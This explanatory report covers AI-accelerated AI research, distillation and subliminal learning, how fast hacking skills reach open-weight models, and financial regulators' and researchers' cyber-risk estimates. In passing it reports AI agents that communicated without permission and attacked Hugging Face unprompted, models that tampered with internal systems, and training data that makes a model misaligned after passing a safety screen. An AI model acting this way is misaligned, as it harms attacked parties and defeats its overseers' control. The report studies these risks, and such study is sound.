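METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. So Anthropic's models help people make better models, but are still some way from making their successors alone. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

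Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a laboratory speeds up its research. But readers now have to trust METR, particularly on the 80% figure. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

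### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and from better software, meaning improved algorithms and designs. If the two used to contribute equally and only software progress speeds up, its speed has to triple for the overall speed to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

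Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If labour counts for a share α of the result, then speeding up software progress s times with the same compute requires

labour uplift = s^(1/α)

Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so α is 0.5 and the uplift is s², or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she estimates the current uplift at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

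The result depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. For a threefold speed-up of software, an α of 0.75 gives an uplift of 4.3, and an α of 0.25 gives 81. An uplift of 81 is hard to believe, which suggests either that labour matters more than an α of 0.25 implies or that progress has not doubled.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful as before, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That assumption may not hold, because agents can write long code where a person would write ten lines. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

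### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

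In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

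On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

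A threshold that takes expectations into account is sensible, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that Anthropic keeps its forecasts secret. It did not say which future models it meant, how much they would speed up its research, or when.

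### Distillation: learning from another model's answers

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student can be smaller than the teacher and built quite differently. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing products, but the technique itself is not illegal.

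In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had already accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3.

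Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Distillation can be a standard technique and still break a contract, particularly if a company hides its identity to get access. Account records may show how many answers a company collected, but measuring how much those answers contributed to its model would require training the same model without them.

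The Decoder suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. It reports that the model came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind leading models in hacking and mathematics. In the joint British and American test, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, and K3 could not complete the hardest levels.

The idea is plausible because a student model learns mainly what its teacher's answers contain, and closed models usually refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers. If it is right, the safeguards on a closed model keep some of its hacking skill out of models that learn from it, as well as stopping its own users from attacking people. But K3 may instead be weak at hacking because Moonshot spent less effort on it or had fewer good practice tasks, and a shortage of hacking answers would not explain K3's poor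 mathematics.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so competitors had far fewer chances to collect its answers than they had with Fable. Illegally resold access, which Britain's NCSC has seen attackers use, weakens that protection.

### Traits hidden in training data

A student model can acquire traits its developer did not intend to teach it. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The sequences contained no mention of cats, but a student trained on them sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal or began an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model, and another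 group found it in Gemma.

The effect mostly does not occur when the student and teacher come from different base models, so it is more of a concern for a laboratory that trains new models on data from its own older ones than for a company that distils a competitor's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If the effect occurs only with LoRA, developers could avoid it by training in another way. However, the paper's experiments use open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

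In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

A laboratory therefore has to test the trained model as well as check the data that its agents write. For cyber risk, the obvious case is a programming assistant that has learned from harmless-looking examples to leave certain kinds of flaw in its code, though no known attack has worked this way.

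### How soon do restricted hacking skills become public?

Automated research and distillation both affect a measurable delay, the time it takes for a skill that first appears in a restricted model to appear in one that anyone can download. AISI estimated this delay for cyber skills in mid-2026 at four to seven months. On its office range, an open-weight model first completed an attack only about three months after a closed one did, although with a lower success rate. K3's ExploitBench results suggest a longer delay for writing difficult exploits.

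Four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. The waterworks in the earlier example installed its fix 190 days after defenders learned of the flaw. If a restricted model had found that flaw on its first day of use, an open-weight model with similar skill might well have been released before the waterworks installed the fix.

Faster research could shorten the delay or lengthen it. If open-weight models are six points behind on some scale and gain one point a month, they need six months to reach today's best level, or three if AI doubles their rate of progress. But if only the leading laboratory speeds up, its lead grows and each new skill takes longer to reach the public. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Kimi K3's result on post-training suggests that developers of open models can also automate some of their research, and they can use closed models to help.

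Developers can try to keep a skill out of a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

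The removal therefore reduced the 57.5-point improvement by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter to an attacker with only one try, but most attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a model with an 81% chance of success would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries.

It is not surprising that so much skill remained, since much of it comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making K3.1 Pro a poor programmer. Because of the same overlap, removing this skill also hurts defenders. A volunteer who checks bug reports needs a model that can tell whether an attack works, and a less capable open-weight model will be worse at that.

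Removing the material still has some value, because the model then lacks the skill from the start, whereas users can train a model out of refusing. But anyone with the weights can collect public write-ups of old attacks and train the model on them. A score measured before such training is therefore only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

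## Forecasts, risk estimates and official judgements

The harm that a bank or a government should expect depends on how soon a hacking skill becomes public, who attacks, how often they succeed and whether the damage spreads. Nobody has measured all of these. Financial regulators have mostly relied on argument where measurements are missing, while a few research groups have tried to produce numerical estimates.

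### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, adopted a formal warning about advanced AI models with hacking skills. According to its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), researchers have until now rarely found serious flaws in widely used software, and suppliers have usually had 90 days to fix one before it was made public. The ESRB expects AI models to find many more such flaws.

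Banks would then struggle to keep up with the patches. They test each patch before installing it, because a faulty one can stop payments just as an attack can. If too many critical patches arrive together, a bank has to leave some flaws open or test less carefully. For example, if 30 urgent patches arrive each month and a bank can test only 20, it will be 60 patches behind after six months.

Banks would also have less time to defend themselves. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) says a model can now produce in minutes or hours an exploit that used to take experts days or weeks, and calls this a "collapse of defensive time buffers". Its background note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), adds that attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. If they do this faster than a bank can test and install the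 patch, the bank has no safe way to respond in time.

In the last step, problems spread from individual banks to the whole financial system. Banks share much of their software and many of their suppliers, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. Payment and settlement systems are especially sensitive because they have few substitutes. Customers may also move their money out of banks they no longer trust. The ESRB knows of no fully effective way to contain simultaneous failures.

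The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but attackers more in the short to medium term. Defenders have to keep services running, follow rules on testing, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems. Small institutions have fewer specialists, and European institutions cannot count on access to the best models. According to the ESRB's note, Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from users in its access programme, citing American export controls.

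| Step | What the ESRB based it on | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Models find flaws and carry out attacks | AISI's office range and reports on the models | An open-weight model has finished the range |
| Patches overload defenders | Reasoning about how banks rank and test patches | PHP's security team had a backlog and took 71 days over its most urgent fix |
| Exploits arrive before patches | Reports that models need less than a day | Exploit code for the PHP flaws appeared 12 hours before the official fix |
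| Many institutions fail at once | Reasoning about shared software and suppliers | No such case in the FBI, CISA or NCSC notices |
| Attackers gain more at first | Reasoning about what slows defenders down | The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |

Only the first step is based mainly on measurements, and those come from an undefended cyber range. The ESRB states that models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems", which has been shown on the range but not against a bank. The ESRB acknowledges in a footnote that data on real-world use are limited.

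The later steps are plausible, and the PHP case supports two of them. But the ESRB gives no figures for how many patches banks can handle or how many banks use the same product, though supervisors could collect both.

The note also contains three hypothetical scenarios, without estimates of their likelihood. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and crypto firms, and most of the wider damage comes from customers moving their money elsewhere. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks for years without disrupting them. A state attacks payment and settlement systems only in the worst scenario, where it also runs a disinformation campaign and leaks its model to criminals.

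The warning does not itself require banks to act, but the European Central Bank had separately asked the largest ones for action plans by 31 October. In June the ESRB also raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March, according to *ESRB*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

Other authorities have reached similar views. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that in May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said the best models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, thinks the models may sharply increase cyber risks, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*. This agreement is weaker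 evidence than independent findings would be, because few outsiders have tested these models and the authorities probably relied on the same tests.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks. However, they could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

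They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. For data theft and ransomware, they judged that its contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes, although one of their sources had recorded an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks. People still had to guide the AI agents, which ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors.

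Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They saw early signs of these abilities, but at a level well below what would be required. Experts disagreed widely about the future, with some considering human extinction plausible and others thinking that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour.

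In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, applied nearly the same three conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chaired the February report, said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly, to include any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system.

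OpenAI's agents arguably meet the UN definition, since they had communicated without permission for days before they attacked. They do not meet the February definition, because Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers within days. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defended the company's view that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It made eight claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. However, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of its models' recent attacks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model,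 raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

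The low rating may also hold for more capable models if it reflects good training, but it will stop applying as models improve if it reflects their current inability to do enough damage. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

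### A loss model, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate losses directly. They built models of nine kinds of attack, among them ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure, and calculated the yearly damage from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

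They first used past cases and threat reports to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. AI may change any of the four factors by bringing in less skilled attackers, letting each one try more often, improving their chances of success or helping them reach richer victims. A computer then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

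The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $54 million |

The loss rises 5.4 times, although no factor more than doubles, because the factors are multiplied together, and so are their errors. If each of the four figures with AI could independently be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be wrong by about a factor of four, which gives a range from $13.5 million to $216 million.

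Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. They estimated that the risk would be much higher still if AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they used.

These results rest on little human evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them, but for only one scenario. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. Where people and language models estimated the same thing, the models predicted less total risk and gave more confident estimates. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attempts, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues rightly advise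 against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their risk model is more useful for identifying which factor two people disagree about.

An expected loss also doesn't show whether many break-ins would happen at once, which can make a risk systemic. In the example with AI, 90 break-ins a year cost $54 million. If there were none for nine years and then 900 in one week of the tenth, the yearly average would be the same, assuming the same loss per break-in. But repair firms could probably handle 90 victims spread over a year, while 900 in a week would leave many waiting and increase their losses. An expected loss therefore cannot confirm or refute the ESRB's warning.

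### Expert surveys and insurers' scenarios

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked 18 experts, two of whom left after an hour, how likely a cybercrime group was to develop and deploy malware successfully with the help of a given model. The baseline without AI was 25%, and the paper concluded that the models of the time might add 5–10%. The resulting probability would be 30–35% if that means percentage points, or 26–28% if it means a relative increase.

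Surveys on loss of control cover far more extreme outcomes. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome caused specifically by an inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question, or differences between the people who answered each version, affected the result. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and forecasters with good track records gave 0.38%. Both groups were well informed, so the eightfold gap between their estimates is a reason not to rely on either number.

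Insurers instead estimate how much a widespread attack would cost. In 2017 Lloyd's of London modelled a scenario in which criminals obtained details of a flaw in a widely used operating system, and estimated losses of $9.7 billion for a large event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one. The NotPetya attack that summer cost about as much as the lower estimate. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on the attack's severity.

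Neither scenario was about AI, which would mainly change how likely such attacks are. The second estimate is much larger partly because Lloyd's included lost economic output around the world. Like the ESRB, Lloyd's assumed that the greatest danger lies in services that everyone depends on.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known general case against expecting sudden harm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. (Both also contributed to the International AI Safety Report.) They argue that a new ability has little effect until people have built products around it and organisations have changed how they work, which can take decades. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on the access and permissions people give it, as well as on its intelligence. They expect ordinary defences around the target to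 be the main protection against misuse, and AI can strengthen those defences too, as earlier bug-finding tools did.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports lower estimates of the risk. Only a few dozen servers are known to have been compromised in the PHP attacks, although millions ran PHP. The NCSC thinks good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and no investigator has described AI helping anyone to stop a physical process at a plant.

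The main reply is that slow adoption holds back defenders much more than attackers. A bank needs months to approve a new security tool, while criminals were using ARTEX within about a month of its release. Bengio and colleagues also point out that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, a problem attackers do not have.

The sceptics are therefore most convincing about well-run organisations, which have the defences they describe, and least convincing about waterworks with old controllers or small firms with forgotten portals, which are exposed because they are slow to change. The risk to the financial system depends mainly on whether problems at the least protected institutions spread. Problems at most small banks probably would not, but those at a poorly defended supplier could affect the hundreds of banks it serves.

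### How earlier forecasts have fared

Statements about what AI cannot do have quickly become outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and they considered models too large to put inside malware. By June, the Toronto worm was installing a model on infected machines that had GPUs, and by July the best closed models finished AISI's office range in six or seven of ten attempts. Both results come from laboratory tests without active defenders, so the February judgements may still describe most real attacks.

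In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That judgement has been nearly right for attacks by criminals and spies, since people still choose the targets in the campaigns the FBI describes. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which forecasters who considered only human attackers would have missed.

Forecasts of the kinds of attack have been more accurate. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing techniques. Its reports from late 2026 describe much the same pattern, although the marked rise came later than the forecast implied.

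The ESRB predicted that attackers would eventually obtain comparable models, and this began to come true within weeks, when Kimi K3 finished the office range in July. It also predicted that defenders will gain more in the long run, but testing that will take years.
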